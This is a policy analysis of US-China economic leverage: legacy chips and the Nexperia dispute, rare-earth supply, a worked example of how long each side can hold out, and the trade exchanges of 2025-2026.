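China can also do much more harm than it suffers if the United States does not retaliate. The advantage is greatest when Beijing withholds small quantities of specialised materials from chosen American buyers, because it loses hardly any revenue and keeps its other customers. The advantage is smallest for antimony, which Americans can buy elsewhere at a higher price.

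## Whether legacy chips give China comparable leverage

In October 2025 China blocked chip exports from one company's Chinese factories, and within a month Honda had stopped a car plant in Mexico because it lacked the parts. These were legacy chips, which are made with older processes, usually 28 nanometres and above. They do simple jobs in cars, appliances, machinery and weapons, such as switching on a motor or protecting a circuit from a surge. If China could cut off other foreign manufacturers as easily, it would have a second quick way to retaliate against a penalty for tampering, besides withholding magnets.

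### Why a cheap part can stop an expensive product

A factory can't complete a circuit board without all of its transistors, and it often can't substitute a similar one because engineers design each board around parts of a particular size, voltage and switching speed. Parts for cars must also survive years of heat, cold and damp. AEC-Q101, the car industry's standard for transistors and diodes, includes stress tests that run for 1,000 hours, or about six weeks.

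Even if a rival's chip has already passed the required tests, the company that makes a brake controller still has to test it in its own product, and the carmaker has to approve the change. If the new chip has a different shape, the circuit board also has to be redesigned. Qualifying a replacement therefore usually takes months, even when another supplier has plenty to sell. Makers of medical devices and industrial machines face similar delays.

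Losses from a chip shortage can far exceed the value of the chips. The global shortage that began during the pandemic cost the car industry over $210 billion, according to *Chinese Mature Node Overcapacity: Unfounded Fears* (Ebrahimi, 2024). No government caused that shortage to extract a concession, so it is evidence of how vulnerable carmakers are, but not of China's ability to exploit that vulnerability.

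### China's share of production

China had 22 percent of the world's capacity for older chipmaking processes in 2021. The Taiwanese research firm TrendForce (2025) forecasts 49 percent by 2030 and thinks the share could pass half. Another forecast, in Tom's Hardware's *China's mature chips to make up 28 percent of world production*, is that China's share will rise from 28 to 39 percent by 2027.

American policy has contributed to this growth. TrendForce attributes China's focus on older processes to US export restrictions, which keep its chipmakers away from the newest ones. The Chinese government has also raised $95 billion for its national semiconductor fund over three rounds. An analyst quoted by Tom's Hardware says several types of legacy chip are already in oversupply. A glut makes it easier for buyers to find another supplier today, but they will have fewer alternatives later if low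 prices drive factories outside China out of business.

These shares measure only the capacity to make wafers, the thin silicon discs on which a plant produces many chips at once. A second plant then cuts up the wafer, puts each chip in a protective case with metal contacts, and tests it. This stage, called packaging and testing, can take place in another country. Carmakers can't use unpackaged chips, and packaging plants can't operate without wafers, so a government that controls either stage can halt supply. A chip from a German wafer plant counts as German capacity even if it must be packaged in Guangdong before a German carmaker can use it.

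### The Nexperia dispute

The Chinese company Wingtech owns Nexperia, a chipmaker based in Nijmegen in the Netherlands that sells diodes, transistors and simple logic chips. Its wafer plants are in Hamburg and Manchester, and its packaging plants are in China, Malaysia and the Philippines. About 70 percent of the chips it made in Europe went to China to be finished, according to the BBC's *China to ease chip export ban in new trade deal*.

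On 30 September 2025 the Dutch economy minister, Vincent Karremans, invoked the Goods Availability Act, a law in force since 1952 that no minister had used before. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025), the order barred Nexperia from changing its assets, intellectual property, business activities or staff for one year. The minister could also block or reverse company decisions, but normal production could continue. Officials accuse Nexperia's chief executive of improperly transferring money, technology and product assets to a foreign entity (Government of the Netherlands, *Update on invoking Goods Availability Act*, 2025). They feared that Europe would lose access to Nexperia's chips in an emergency.

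Some of Nexperia's board members had meanwhile gone to the Amsterdam Court of Appeal. Its Enterprise Chamber, which handles company disputes, suspended the chief executive and put all but one of the company's shares under a trustee. The Dutch government insists that the court acted independently.

The intervention was meant to keep Nexperia's chips available but led to a shortage. China's Ministry of Commerce responded to it by forbidding Nexperia's Chinese arm and its subcontractors to export certain finished components and sub-assemblies. The Dutch headquarters then suspended wafer deliveries to its Chinese packaging plant, a step that became public on 31 October, according to Automotive Logistics' *Semiconductor supply chain disruption*.

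Honda reported the clearest losses. It began adjusting output at its North American plants on 27 October and stopped its plant in Celaya, Mexico, the next day, according to CDG News' *Honda trims profit outlook as tariffs and Nexperia fallout disrupt production* (2025). The Celaya plant can build about 200,000 vehicles a year, mainly for the United States. SemiMedia reports that Honda expected chip shortages to reduce its North American sales by roughly 110,000 vehicles and its operating profit by about 150 billion yen, or $1 billion. Honda lowered its worldwide sales forecast by 280,000 vehicles, but Bloomberg's *Honda Cuts Outlook on Global Chip Shortage, Gloomy EV Demand* (2025) attributes that cut partly to weak demand in Asia. In Europe, Volkswagen and Volvo Cars warned of possible temporary shutdowns, and Jaguar Land Rover called the shortage a threat to its business, according to a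 BBC story that Capital FM reposted.

China eased the block in early November, after Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in South Korea. The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025), dated 1 November, includes a Chinese commitment to allow exports of Nexperia's chips to resume. By 6 November the Ministry of Commerce had approved some export licences. It then announced exemptions for civilian use but did not define the term, according to The Star's *China grants exemptions to export curbs on Nexperia chips for civilian use* (2025). German and Japanese companies had already reported new deliveries. On 19 November Karremans suspended his order and called China's measures "a show of goodwill".

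The shortage continued because the Chinese plant still lacked European wafers. Beijing could lift its own ban, but it couldn't force wafer shipments from Hamburg. In December, Honda announced that it would stop two plants in Japan for two days and three joint-venture plants in China for five, according to Jiji Press' *Honda to Cut Production in Japan, China due to Chip Shortage* (2025). When a reporter asked about shortages at Chinese and foreign carmakers, China's Ministry of Commerce replied that it had already created the conditions for stable supply by granting exemptions. In another statement, it blamed the Dutch for the disruption.

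### Where the dispute stands in late 2026

Nexperia now operates as two separate companies. The Dutch headquarters can't use the packaging plants in China, and the Chinese arm can't get wafers from Europe. In Yicai Global's *Chipmaker Nexperia Has Rebuilt Supply Chain in China Despite Control Dispute* (2026), the head of the Chinese arm says his company began looking for Chinese wafers in late 2025 and reached trial production in July and August 2026. He expects its three main product lines to have an entirely Chinese supply chain by the end of the year. He has an interest in sounding confident, but even by his account, reaching trial production took about nine months.

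Nexperia is also suing Wingtech, along with Nexperia's Chinese arm and former chief executive Zhang Xuezheng, for $2 billion in damages, according to Evertiq's *Nexperia sues Wingtech for $2 billion in damages* (2026). Wingtech has its own claim in Guangdong and provisionally values it at about €1 billion. On 11 November the Enterprise Chamber ordered Wingtech to withdraw some of its claims in China, with penalties of up to €300 million if it disobeys. Wingtech says it will appeal and that the ruling has no effect in China, according to Global Times' *Wingtech to appeal Dutch court's provisional ruling on Nexperia dispute* (2026).

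The court-appointed officials who oversee Nexperia plan to sound out investors about buying a stake. They deny intending to divide the company, but Wingtech says they proposed doing so, according to Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026). Nexperia's interim chief executive, Stefan Tilger, said in November that the two halves could still reunite.

American rules could complicate any settlement. Washington put Wingtech on the Entity List in December 2024, and the US Affiliates Rule would extend such restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed firms. The rule is suspended until 10 January 2027, according to DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026).

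### How far the case can be generalised

The Nexperia case shows that losing very simple chips can stop a car factory about as quickly as losing magnets. It also shows that China can interrupt the supply of chips it doesn't make, because the plants that package them are on its territory. China could therefore also interrupt supply from another foreign company that packages most of its chips there.

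But Nexperia was just one unusually exposed firm. Its wafers came from Europe, so the case is weak evidence about the power China will gain from its growing share of wafer production. The case may understate that power, because a Chinese company that makes its own wafers would not have lost its supply as Nexperia's Chinese operations did when the Dutch headquarters retaliated.

The block's results are also uncertain. The Netherlands suspended its order after seven weeks, which Beijing could count as a success, but Wingtech did not regain control of the company. The United States and China settled other matters in the same deal, including the suspension of China's October mineral controls, so it is hard to tell how much leverage the chips alone gave Beijing.

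The pressure fell mainly on European and Japanese companies. Some of Honda's lost output was in North America, which gave Washington a reason to raise the matter with Beijing. But China was punishing a decision that the American government had not made, so the case doesn't show how long Washington would keep a penalty in place if American carmakers were the main victims.

### How Washington rates the risk

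The United States opened an investigation into Chinese legacy chips in December 2024 under Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, which allows tariffs against unfair foreign practices. A year later the Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR 2025) concluded that China was trying to dominate the semiconductor industry and that the resulting dependence was a risk to American economic security. It counted more than 100 Chinese industrial plans for semiconductors over 25 years. China's last published targets were 56 percent of international sales and 80 percent of domestic sales.

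USTR responded with a new tariff set at zero until June 2027, when it will rise to a rate USTR has not yet chosen. The new tariff comes on top of an older one. Mondaq's *Blank Slate or Bargaining Chip?* describes the older tariff's history.

| From | US Section 301 tariffs on Chinese semiconductors |
|---|---|
| 23 August 2018 | 25% |
| 1 January 2025 | 50% |
| 23 December 2025 | 50%, plus a new tariff of 0% |
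| 23 June 2027 | 50%, plus a rate due by 24 May 2027 |

In November 2026 USTR also proposed a 20 percent tariff on Chinese imports, on top of at least some existing duties, because of industrial overcapacity. The tariff is not yet in force, according to China Money Network's *U.S. Proposes New Tariffs on China and 13 Other Trade Partners* (2026).

The zero rate suggests that Washington regards legacy chips as a serious long-term danger but not an emergency. The delay gives importers 18 months to qualify other suppliers. It also gives Trump something to trade in negotiations with Beijing, as JD Supra's *Blank Slate or Bargaining Chip?* points out, so the schedule may reflect the truce as much as any judgement about risk. USTR cites the restrictions on gallium, germanium and antimony as evidence that China is willing to exploit dependence. It doesn't mention Nexperia, although Honda had stopped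 production at the Celaya plant less than two months before.

The tariffs are also poorly suited to reducing the kind of dependence that can stop factories. They cover 18 categories of silicon, wafers, chips and chip parts, but not the chips inside an imported washing machine or brake controller. A higher tariff on loose chips could encourage manufacturers to import more finished assemblies from China. The investigation did cover such products, but a manufacturer can't easily reduce its exposure if it doesn't know who made the chips in its components.

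### Legacy chips and the three tests

China's share of legacy chip capacity falls well short of Fishman's market-share standard. Even if it reaches 49 percent in 2030, other countries will still have about half, compared with 10 percent or less in magnets. But a single buyer can depend almost completely on one Chinese factory for a part, as some of Nexperia's customers did.

Other companies already make similar transistors and diodes, whereas dysprosium has no substitute in magnets. But requalification takes months, so legacy chips can work as a chokepoint for particular products in a three-month dispute. Over a year or two, most manufacturers could switch if other factories had spare capacity.

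Withholding legacy chips would also hurt China more than withholding magnets does. The Nexperia dispute stopped car plants in China, and industry insiders told Yicai Global that rival manufacturers had probably taken some market share from Nexperia's Chinese arm. A general embargo would do wider damage, because China is spending heavily to win foreign customers for these chips and an embargo would give them a reason to leave. Beijing could limit the harm by blocking a few parts for a few buyers, but those buyers could replace a few parts more easily than a whole range.

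Legacy chips therefore give China less leverage than magnets do, but that leverage is growing. TrendForce expects Chinese companies to account for nearly 70 percent of new 12-inch wafer capacity for older processes, according to I-Connect007. Capacity on 8-inch wafers, which many power chips still need, is shrinking worldwide, while AI servers are increasing demand for those chips. The ten largest contract chipmakers used about 80 percent of their 8-inch capacity in 2025 and nearly 90 percent in 2026. That leaves roughly half as much spare capacity to replace a lost supplier as when China blocked Nexperia's exports.

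The dispute has also led both sides to reduce their dependence. If Nexperia's Chinese arm manages to use only Chinese wafers, a European company will no longer be able to stop its production by withholding wafers. Foreign buyers are building supply chains that avoid China, which will limit how many of them Beijing can threaten even as China's share of world capacity rises.

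## How long each side can hold out

A magnet embargo can stop factories within weeks, while a chip cut-off does most of its harm after a year or more. The side that is ahead in a short dispute may therefore lose a long one. Fishman argues that the outcome of an economic war depends more on which side can better withstand damage than on which can do more damage to the other's GDP.

Endurance is how long a state can bear a cut-off. It depends partly on politics, since some governments give way to public anger sooner than others. The rest depends on how long stocks last, how fast the damage grows once they run out, and when substitutes arrive.

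### An invented example

Suppose the target state cuts off minerals on the day the enforcing state cuts off chips. The enforcing state has enough minerals for two months. It then loses 10 a month until substitutes arrive at the end of month 24, so its total loss is 22 × 10 = 220. The target state loses nothing at first because its installed chips keep running, but its monthly loss grows by 0.5 each month as it falls further behind. After *T* months its total loss is 0.25*T*².

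| End of month | Enforcing state's total loss (minerals) | Target state's total loss (chips) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10 | 2.25 |
| 6 | 40 | 9 |
| 12 | 100 | 36 |
| 24 | 220 | 144 |
| 30 | 220 | 225 |
| 36 | 220 | 324 |

The mineral cut-off has done more total damage than the chip cut-off from month 3 until about month 30, after which the chip cut-off has done more. If the dispute ended after one year, the enforcing state would have lost almost three times as much as the target. If it ended after three years, the target would have lost about 50% more than the enforcing state.

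The enforcing state's bargaining position improves before the two sides' total losses are equal. A government deciding whether to hold out should weigh future losses, because it can't recover past ones. In month 20, each state loses about 10, but the enforcing state expects relief within four months, while the target expects its losses to keep growing.

*Tradeable Import Certificates for Strategic Supply Security* (2026) models bargaining between two countries in a trade crisis. The country under more political pressure makes a concession worth half the difference between the two countries' pressure levels. If the monthly losses in the example stand for pressure, the enforcing state would concede 3.5 in month 6, when it loses 10 and the target loses 3. In month 20 neither would concede anything, and in month 30 the target would concede 7.5. If a country's public dislikes giving in to coercion,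 the model lets supplies fall by some share before the shortage puts any pressure on the government, much as if the country had a larger stock.

In this example, the outcome depends more on the size of the enforcing state's mineral stocks than on how soon substitutes arrive. If mineral substitutes took nine years to arrive instead of two, the enforcing state's total loss would rise from 220 to 1,060, but the chip cut-off would still overtake the mineral cut-off in month 38. If the enforcing state had enough minerals for 11 months, the mineral cut-off would never be ahead. The target would never fall behind if it could fully replace the lost chips by month 29, because its total loss would stop at about 210, below the enforcing state's 220.

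### Stocks

Some buyers are much better prepared than others. Hyundai and Kia hold about a year's supply of rare earths and magnets for their electric and hybrid cars, according to Camba, while other carmakers had to stop production lines in spring 2025. The US Defense Logistics Agency has enough oxides and alloys to sustain production of selected weapons for several months. CSIS reports that the Trump administration has since added $2 billion to the National Defense Stockpile, which holds many materials besides rare earths, and started a separate economic reserve called Project Vault.

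A year's stock of rare earths in every factory would remove much of Beijing's advantage in a short dispute. It would also be fairly cheap, because American buyers spend little on Chinese rare earths. But carmakers need finished magnets of a particular shape and strength, so a reserve of oxide is useful only if someone outside China can turn it into magnets. Much of the material would also have to come from China, where licensing officials can see who is stocking up and delay the extra shipments.

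### New supply outside China

The 24 months in the example match Bessent's forecast of how long it will take to break China's hold on rare earths. A new mine typically takes nine years, but some substitutes can arrive sooner, because companies can add separation equipment at an existing mine or redesign a motor to use less dysprosium.

By CSIS's count, five US departments and agencies have committed more than $7.3 billion to the effort. In July 2025 the Department of Defense agreed to buy $400 million of shares in MP Materials, which owns the Mountain Pass mine in California. It also guaranteed the company a minimum price of $110 per kilogram for ten years for its neodymium and praseodymium, and agreed to buy all the magnets from a planned second factory. The price guarantee is probably the most useful part of the deal, because low Chinese prices have ruined this business before.

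The International Energy Agency (IEA) estimates that meeting demand for magnet rare earths outside China would take about $60 billion of public and private investment over ten years, according to Industrial Info Resources' *IEA Highlights Strengthening Rare Earth Supply Chains*. The American commitments amount to roughly an eighth of that. CSIS also lists nearly $4 billion in letters of intent from the US Export-Import Bank, which are not yet loans.

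Output has grown more slowly than funding. Mountain Pass produced 8,900 tons of rare-earth compounds and metals in 2025, the most the United States had produced in decades, but this met only a third of American demand. The tonnage also overstates the American position, because the mine yields mainly light rare earths. CSIS describes plans to add heavy rare-earth separation there.

Two companies have made progress in producing heavy rare earths outside China. In May 2025 the Australian company Lynas became the first outside China to produce commercial quantities of dysprosium oxide, at its plant in Malaysia. In August 2026 terbium oxide from Energy Fuels' mill in Utah passed a large Japanese magnet maker's tests (Arnoldi, 2026, *US rare earths producer Energy Fuels' terbium meets Japanese magnet maker qualification*). These results show that heavy rare earths can be produced outside China,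 but passing one customer's tests doesn't show that the mill can produce enough to supply a car industry.

Equipment is another constraint. The IEA's *Supply concentration, export restrictions and declining investment* notes that only a handful of companies outside China make important rare-earth processing equipment, which often costs much more and takes a long time to deliver. Global Rift's *Why the West Can't Quit China's Rare Earths* (2026) reports that, for some magnet-making machines, the agency found only one supplier outside China, which charged more than ten times the Chinese price. Sulphuric acid, which processors use to prepare the ore, has also become a bottleneck since the disruption in the Middle East and new Chinese export controls.

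The IEA expects demand for magnet rare earths to grow by a third by 2030. *New rare earth supply falls short of rising global demand from EVs* cites a Bloomberg Intelligence forecast that China's share of neodymium and praseodymium will fall by 21 percentage points by 2030, but that shortages will continue. Global Rift reports an IEA estimate that all the projects planned outside China will meet well under a fifth of the world's magnet demand in 2035. World demand includes China's own, so the projects would cover a larger share of what other countries need, though probably still too little to replace Chinese magnets.

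Bessent's two-year timeline looks optimistic even for weapons. CSIS expects MP Materials and Lynas to meet a considerable part of American defence needs by the end of the decade, but is unsure whether they can meet commercial demand, especially for heavy rare earths. Pentagon rules will bar contractors from using Chinese rare earths and magnets from 1 January 2027, and CSIS doubted in 2026 that enough supply from elsewhere would be ready by then.

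### China's substitutes for chips

How long China can hold out depends on how quickly its own industry can replace American chips. In *Understanding Geoeconomics in a Volatile World*, Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2026) used language models to analyze earnings calls and analysts' reports to see how firms react to economic pressure. They found that Chinese firms responded to American semiconductor controls by increasing research and development at home.

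That research has advanced furthest in processors, while memory remains a tighter limit and chipmaking tools are further behind still.

In the example, Chinese production would slow the growth of the target's losses long before it replaced all the lost chips. If the monthly loss levelled off at 6 after month 12, the chip cut-off would not overtake the mineral cut-off until month 43. Smuggled or rented chips would have a similar effect. China's memory shortage makes such rapid improvement unlikely, but the example shows that China can gain more than a year without matching Nvidia.

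### Camba's case for chip controls

Camba concludes that America's leverage would have outlasted China's if both governments had used theirs to the limit in 2025. This conclusion rests on five comparisons between chip and mineral controls.

| | China's minerals | American chips |
|---|---|---|
| Durability | The shock is greatest at the start, and high prices attract new producers | Chinese firms can't learn from the newest chips, software and tools |
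| Replaceability | Other countries have ore and know how to refine it | The United States and its allies supply nearly all the equipment |
| Precision | A ban also raises costs for Chinese manufacturers | Rules can set exact limits on performance |
| Feedback | Each use builds support for other suppliers | Chinese purchases help fund better American chips |
| Sustainability | Pollution and clean-up costs are rising | American companies and investors have deep resources |

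The durability argument is persuasive for the long run. Chinese telecoms and electric-car firms learned much from foreign companies that manufactured in China, and chip controls make that harder to repeat. But leverage that lasts ten years is of little use to a government that gives way in month 6. Camba also expects the new mines and refineries to weaken China's position by the early 2030s if they go to plan, which leaves Beijing several years to use its leverage.

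On replaceability, Camba concedes that dysprosium and terbium supply will grow slowly because the separation is complex, the markets are small and almost all the processing is in China. This concession matters because Beijing began requiring export licences for both metals in April 2025. Australia's large reserves and the West's old refining patents won't help a motor factory until someone builds a refinery. Chips are also hard to replace, and the evidence favours Camba on this point, because a chip industry needs many difficult machines and materials at once, while a refinery mainly needs capital, permits and skilled staff.

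The argument that China's export controls are imprecise is weak. Camba cites a rise of about 40 percent in Chinese neodymium-praseodymium prices in August 2025 as evidence that a ban hurts Chinese manufacturers, but Beijing had not restricted either metal. An export ban should normally leave more material in China, and the IEA reports that gallium, dysprosium and terbium cost about five times as much in Europe as in China. Beijing can also use its licensing system to target particular buyers, as it did with American buyers of yttrium.

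Camba's point about feedback supports selling chips to China more than cutting off sales. Once Washington bans Chinese purchases, they can't pay for the next generation of American chips. And if mineral controls give buyers a reason to build refineries, chip controls give China a reason to build chip plants, as its firms' research spending confirms.

Camba admits that the chip controls need continued cooperation from allies. They also need an American government willing to keep them in place while its own manufacturers run short of magnets. Chip controls probably outlast mineral controls, but that helps an enforcing state only if it can get through the first two or three years.

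### What happened to Japan after 2010

Japan has the longest experience of adjusting to a rare-earth cut-off. In September 2010 its coast guard arrested the captain of a Chinese fishing boat near the Senkaku Islands, which both countries claim, and rare-earth shipments from China to Japan stopped. By some estimates, prices rose tenfold.

In *Market structure and economic sanctions*, Gholz and Hughes (2021) use the episode to argue that market structure largely determines how much a sanction hurts. The important features are how much of the supply the sanctioning state controls, how much of the demand comes from the target, and how easily the target's firms can adjust. China had over 90 percent of supply, so Japan seemed badly exposed, but Gholz and Hughes conclude that Japanese firms adjusted well enough to escape most of the harm.

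Some of the adjustment to China's 2010 rare earth restrictions needed no new mines. The trade was so small that one ship carrying some smuggled rare earths could have met a substantial part of Japan's normal demand. Magnet makers learned to use less dysprosium, and demand for some rare earths never recovered. *Trade and Industrial Policy in Supply Chains* finds that the technological response abroad was so strong that the restrictions may have ended up helping the industries they hurt.

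Stocks helped less than they could have. Santoku, a Japanese rare-earth company, had saved a year's supply of magnet grinding waste that it could recycle. When the crisis came, its customers asked it to build the reserve up to two years' supply instead of using it. This made sense for each customer, but hoarding makes a shortage worse.

Whether the embargo failed depends on what China wanted. It did not win China control of the islands, which Gholz and Hughes treat as the larger aim. But Japan soon released the captain, and China then ended the embargo. Japan may have had other reasons for releasing him, and China may never have intended a long embargo. Still, Japan gave way on the immediate issue before new mines or better magnets could help, as the example would predict for a short dispute.

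China's leverage over Japan then declined unevenly. From 2011 Japan financed rare-earth projects abroad, including a $250 million investment in Lynas, and China's share of light rare-earth mining fell sharply. But prices collapsed again, several new producers struggled, and Lynas needed nearly 15 years to produce its first commercial dysprosium. In January 2026, after the Japanese prime minister spoke about defending Taiwan, China banned exports of dual-use goods to Japan for military purposes. Global Rift cites a later Reuters report that Japan's supplies of rare earths and gallium had fallen to "near zero". Japan was still vulnerable even though it had started adjusting long before any other country.

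The 2010 case may also make adjustment look too easy. Smuggling made up for some of the lost supply then. It is still possible, but Beijing now has a much better chance of noticing it because Chinese exporters must declare the final user of each shipment.

### Why using leverage drives buyers away

In *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation* (2026), Clayton and colleagues use a formal model to explain why leverage decays. In the model, a hegemon is a powerful country that supplies something foreign firms need. It can demand money or political concessions in return for continued access, and a firm will agree only if complying leaves it better off than losing access would.

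Suppose firms in a small country earn 100 with the hegemon's payment system and 60 without it. The hegemon can demand up to 40. If it takes all 40, the country gains nothing from being connected. Its government therefore has a reason to subsidise a domestic payment system beforehand. If that system would let firms earn 80 on their own, the hegemon could demand only 20.

The withdrawal can then spread. A payment system is more useful when more people are on it, so each country that leaves makes it less valuable to the others. If the hegemon's system is now worth 90 to the remaining firms, another country with a domestic system worth 80 has only 10 to lose by leaving. Its departure lowers the value again. Clayton and colleagues call this a "fragmentation doom loop". In their simplest version, every country leaves completely and the hegemon loses all its power. All the countries end up worse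 off than they would have been without a hegemon to coerce them, because each government protected itself without considering the harm to the others.

This loop fits payments best. It partly fits AI chips, since programmers write more software for the most widely used chips. Rare earths work almost the opposite way. When Japan reduced its purchases, Chinese dysprosium remained just as useful to other buyers, and weaker demand tended to lower its price. The lower price gave those buyers a reason to stay with China and left new mines short of customers. For minerals, a lasting withdrawal therefore needs continued subsidies or guaranteed prices.

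Small alternative suppliers can matter a great deal in the model by Clayton and colleagues, who say that the difference between controlling 95 percent and 85 percent of an input is disproportionately large. The model uses a standard production function in which buyers can partly substitute one supplier for another. If a country loses suppliers that account for a share *s* of its spending on an input, the effective cost of that input is multiplied by (1 − *s*)^(−1/(*e* − 1)), where *e* measures how easily buyers can switch. With *e* = 3, losing 95 percent multiplies the cost by about 4.5, losing 85 percent by 2.6 and losing 75 percent by 2, so the first ten points of diversification reduce the damage much more than the next ten.

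Fishman similarly recommends diversifying just enough to break China's rare-earth monopoly, instead of replacing all Chinese supply. But the formula assumes that the remaining suppliers will sell as much as buyers want at the old price, which a refinery already running at full capacity can't do. Clayton and colleagues' claim about a 10 percent alternative also concerns medium-sized economies, whereas the United States is a very large buyer. A small allied industry could keep missile factories supplied while carmakers still ran short.

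Allies could get more from the same money by coordinating. If the United States, Japan and the European Union each subsidise a refinery for domestic buyers only, all three plants may be too small to compete with China's. Fishman notes that "Buy European" proposals have already followed "Buy American" rules. He prefers the Trump administration's proposed trade zone for critical minerals, in which allies would set price floors, finance projects together and buy from one another.

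The model also implies that a hegemon can gain by limiting its own demands. In the payment example, if the hegemon promised never to take more than 20, the country would keep 80 without building anything, and the hegemon would keep its customer and its income. For governed chips, this is an argument for reserving cut-offs for tampering rather than using them to win tariff concessions. Buyers in most countries would then have less reason to look for other chips. Beijing would probably keep looking anyway, because it has seen how quickly Washington can change the rules.

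## What the US-China exchanges of 2025 and 2026 showed

Between December 2024 and December 2026, the United States and China repeatedly restricted each other's supplies of chips and minerals, then negotiated many of the restrictions away. These exchanges are a rough test of the three views of which country can out-escalate the other.

If China has escalation dominance, as Posen believes, Washington is likely to retreat after Beijing restricts minerals and then avoid new curbs on chips. If the United States has it, Beijing is likely to retreat. If each deters the other, as Christensen suggests, both are likely to avoid the moves that would hurt the other most, though they may still make smaller ones. An American retreat would fit Fishman's view as well as Posen's, so it is hard to tell from the record which of them is right.

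### The minerals ban of December 2024

On 2 December 2024 the Biden administration tightened its chip controls, including new limits on high-bandwidth memory. The next day Beijing banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. Washington did not withdraw any of its controls, and six weeks later it announced a licensing system for AI chip exports to most of the world. The Trump administration scrapped that system in May 2025, saying it burdened American companies.

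China got no concession when it first banned mineral exports in retaliation for chip curbs. This is only weak evidence against Chinese escalation dominance, because American buyers could get some of the metals elsewhere and the outgoing administration would not have to deal with the results. China still kept the ban for 11 months, until it had a chance to trade it for something.

### Magnets for design software

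On 2 April 2025 Donald Trump announced an additional 34 percent tariff on Chinese goods. Two days later Beijing matched the tariff and began requiring export licences for rare earths and magnets. Both sides then kept raising tariffs until the additional American rate was 145 percent and the Chinese rate 125 percent. In the same month Washington blocked sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China. That it did so right after the mineral controls is evidence against Chinese escalation dominance, but factories had not yet run short of magnets.

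On 12 May 2025, after talks in Geneva, the United States and China each cut their additional tariffs by 115 percentage points for 90 days. China also promised to suspend its other countermeasures. But China was still slow to issue export licences for magnets, and American officials accused it of breaking the agreement. Beijing, in turn, objected to a US Commerce Department warning to companies, issued the day after the deal, that using Huawei's Ascend chips could violate American export rules. In late May and early June, Washington restricted sales of chip-design software, jet-engine parts and ethane to China.

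The two sides traded concessions on these measures in London on 9 and 10 June. Beijing agreed to approve magnet exports, which recovered that month, and Washington lifted its newest restrictions by early July. In mid-July, Washington also let Nvidia sell the H20 again. Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China* describes this reversal as quiet. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said at the time that the administration had included the chip in the trade deal with the magnets.

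Chinese escalation dominance explains this round fairly well. Washington dropped a chip restriction, while Beijing kept the licensing system that had caused the shortage and only sped up approvals. But Beijing had approved licences slowly after Geneva and moved faster only once it lost access to design software and engine parts, so American counter-pressure may have worked too. The H20 was also an odd concession for China to demand from a position of strength, since Chinese officials were soon urging firms to avoid the chip.

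### The affiliates rule and the Busan truce

On 29 September 2025 the Commerce Department issued the US Affiliates Rule, which extended Entity List restrictions to companies owned by listed firms. China replied ten days later with its much broader rare-earth rules, including the 0.1 percent rule for foreign goods. It also announced controls on some industrial diamonds and on lithium battery technology, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). On 10 October Trump threatened an additional 100 percent tariff and export controls on critical software, both starting on 1 November.

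Trump didn't carry out this threat. He and Xi Jinping met in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October and agreed to a one-year truce.

| | Gave up or suspended | Kept |
|---|---|---|
| United States | The affiliates rule, 10 points of tariffs, new port fees and the threatened 100% tariff | The Entity List, the limits on its best chips and additional tariffs of about 20% |
| China | The October rare-earth rules, the December 2024 minerals ban and its own port fees | The April 2025 licences for rare earths and magnets |

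China also promised to buy American soybeans and other farm goods.

Each government withdrew its newest measures and kept most of its older ones. Beijing did better in one respect, because it got Washington to suspend the affiliates rule, which was already in force, partly by announcing new rules of its own. The most far-reaching of these was not due to start until 1 December. The Straits Times credits China's export controls with helping to make Washington back down in 2025.

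But Beijing also suspended its December 2024 ban, although Washington had not lifted the chip curbs that provoked it. If China had escalation dominance, it should have been able to hold out until Washington lifted those curbs, or at least allowed sales of high-bandwidth memory. Instead it settled for lower tariffs and the suspension of a month-old US rule.

A few weeks later Trump said he would let Nvidia sell the H200 to China. This was a much bigger concession than allowing H20 sales, but China had made no new mineral threat to obtain it.

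### Smaller blows during the truce

Both sides added restrictions despite the truce. On 4 June 2026, a spokesperson for China's Ministry of Commerce protested an American move to close "regulatory loopholes" in chip controls. The statement, reported in Global Times' *China urges US to correct erroneous practices* (2026), contained no threat of retaliation.

Beijing reacted more strongly that month when the Pentagon labelled leading Chinese technology firms as linked to the military. *US-China rare earth clash 2.0* (Seth, 2026) reports that on 22 June Beijing put ten American companies on its export control list and barred 46 from government procurement. Exporters may no longer supply the ten with dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses. The ban also stops anyone outside China from passing on such goods of Chinese origin to them. The suspended October rules would have placed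 similar limits on far more buyers.

The ten include MP Materials and USA Rare Earth, so the listings could make processing equipment harder to get and slow the projects that would weaken China's leverage. But they caused no general shortage, because other American buyers could still apply for licences. Kok (2026), in *China moves against US rare earth, defence firms in ‘calibrated’ response*, treats the listings as a sign that the two countries were still competing even as relations steadied.

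On 5 August China announced its widest package of countermeasures since the truce, according to *Beijing launches its broadest trade retaliation since Busan truce* (2026). It barred Chinese entities from doing business with seven American companies and organisations and tightened controls on drone exports to the United States. It also barred Chinese firms from cooperating with American compliance and certification bodies, which could make it harder to audit governed chips in China. Beijing said it was responding to American restrictions on Chinese drones and routers, and to the addition of more than 40 Chinese companies to a forced-labour blacklist the day after a round of trade talks.

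The consultancy Eurasia Group observed that Beijing had kept these measures reversible ahead of Xi's visit to Washington in September. It also named two American steps that would threaten the truce, including limits on Chinese firms' access to chips through cloud services.

During Xi's visit, the two governments extended the truce from 10 November 2026 to 10 January 2027, as Scott Bessent announced on 23 September (*US, China extend trade truce to Jan 10*, 2026). In October, Washington imposed sanctions on Chinese AI companies, and China's Ministry of Commerce objected (Beijing Review, *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies*, 2026).

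### November 2026

According to *China weighs response to new US AI chip curbs* (Stan, 2026), the truce rested on an unwritten bargain that Washington would hold off on new technology curbs and China would keep critical minerals flowing. By early November each government thought the other was breaking the bargain. On a 6 November call, Bessent and US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer pressed Vice Premier He Lifeng to deliver the rare earths China had promised. The Chinese side expressed "serious concern" about recent American trade restrictions, according to AsiaOne's *US urges China to meet rare earths, agriculture commitments* (2026).

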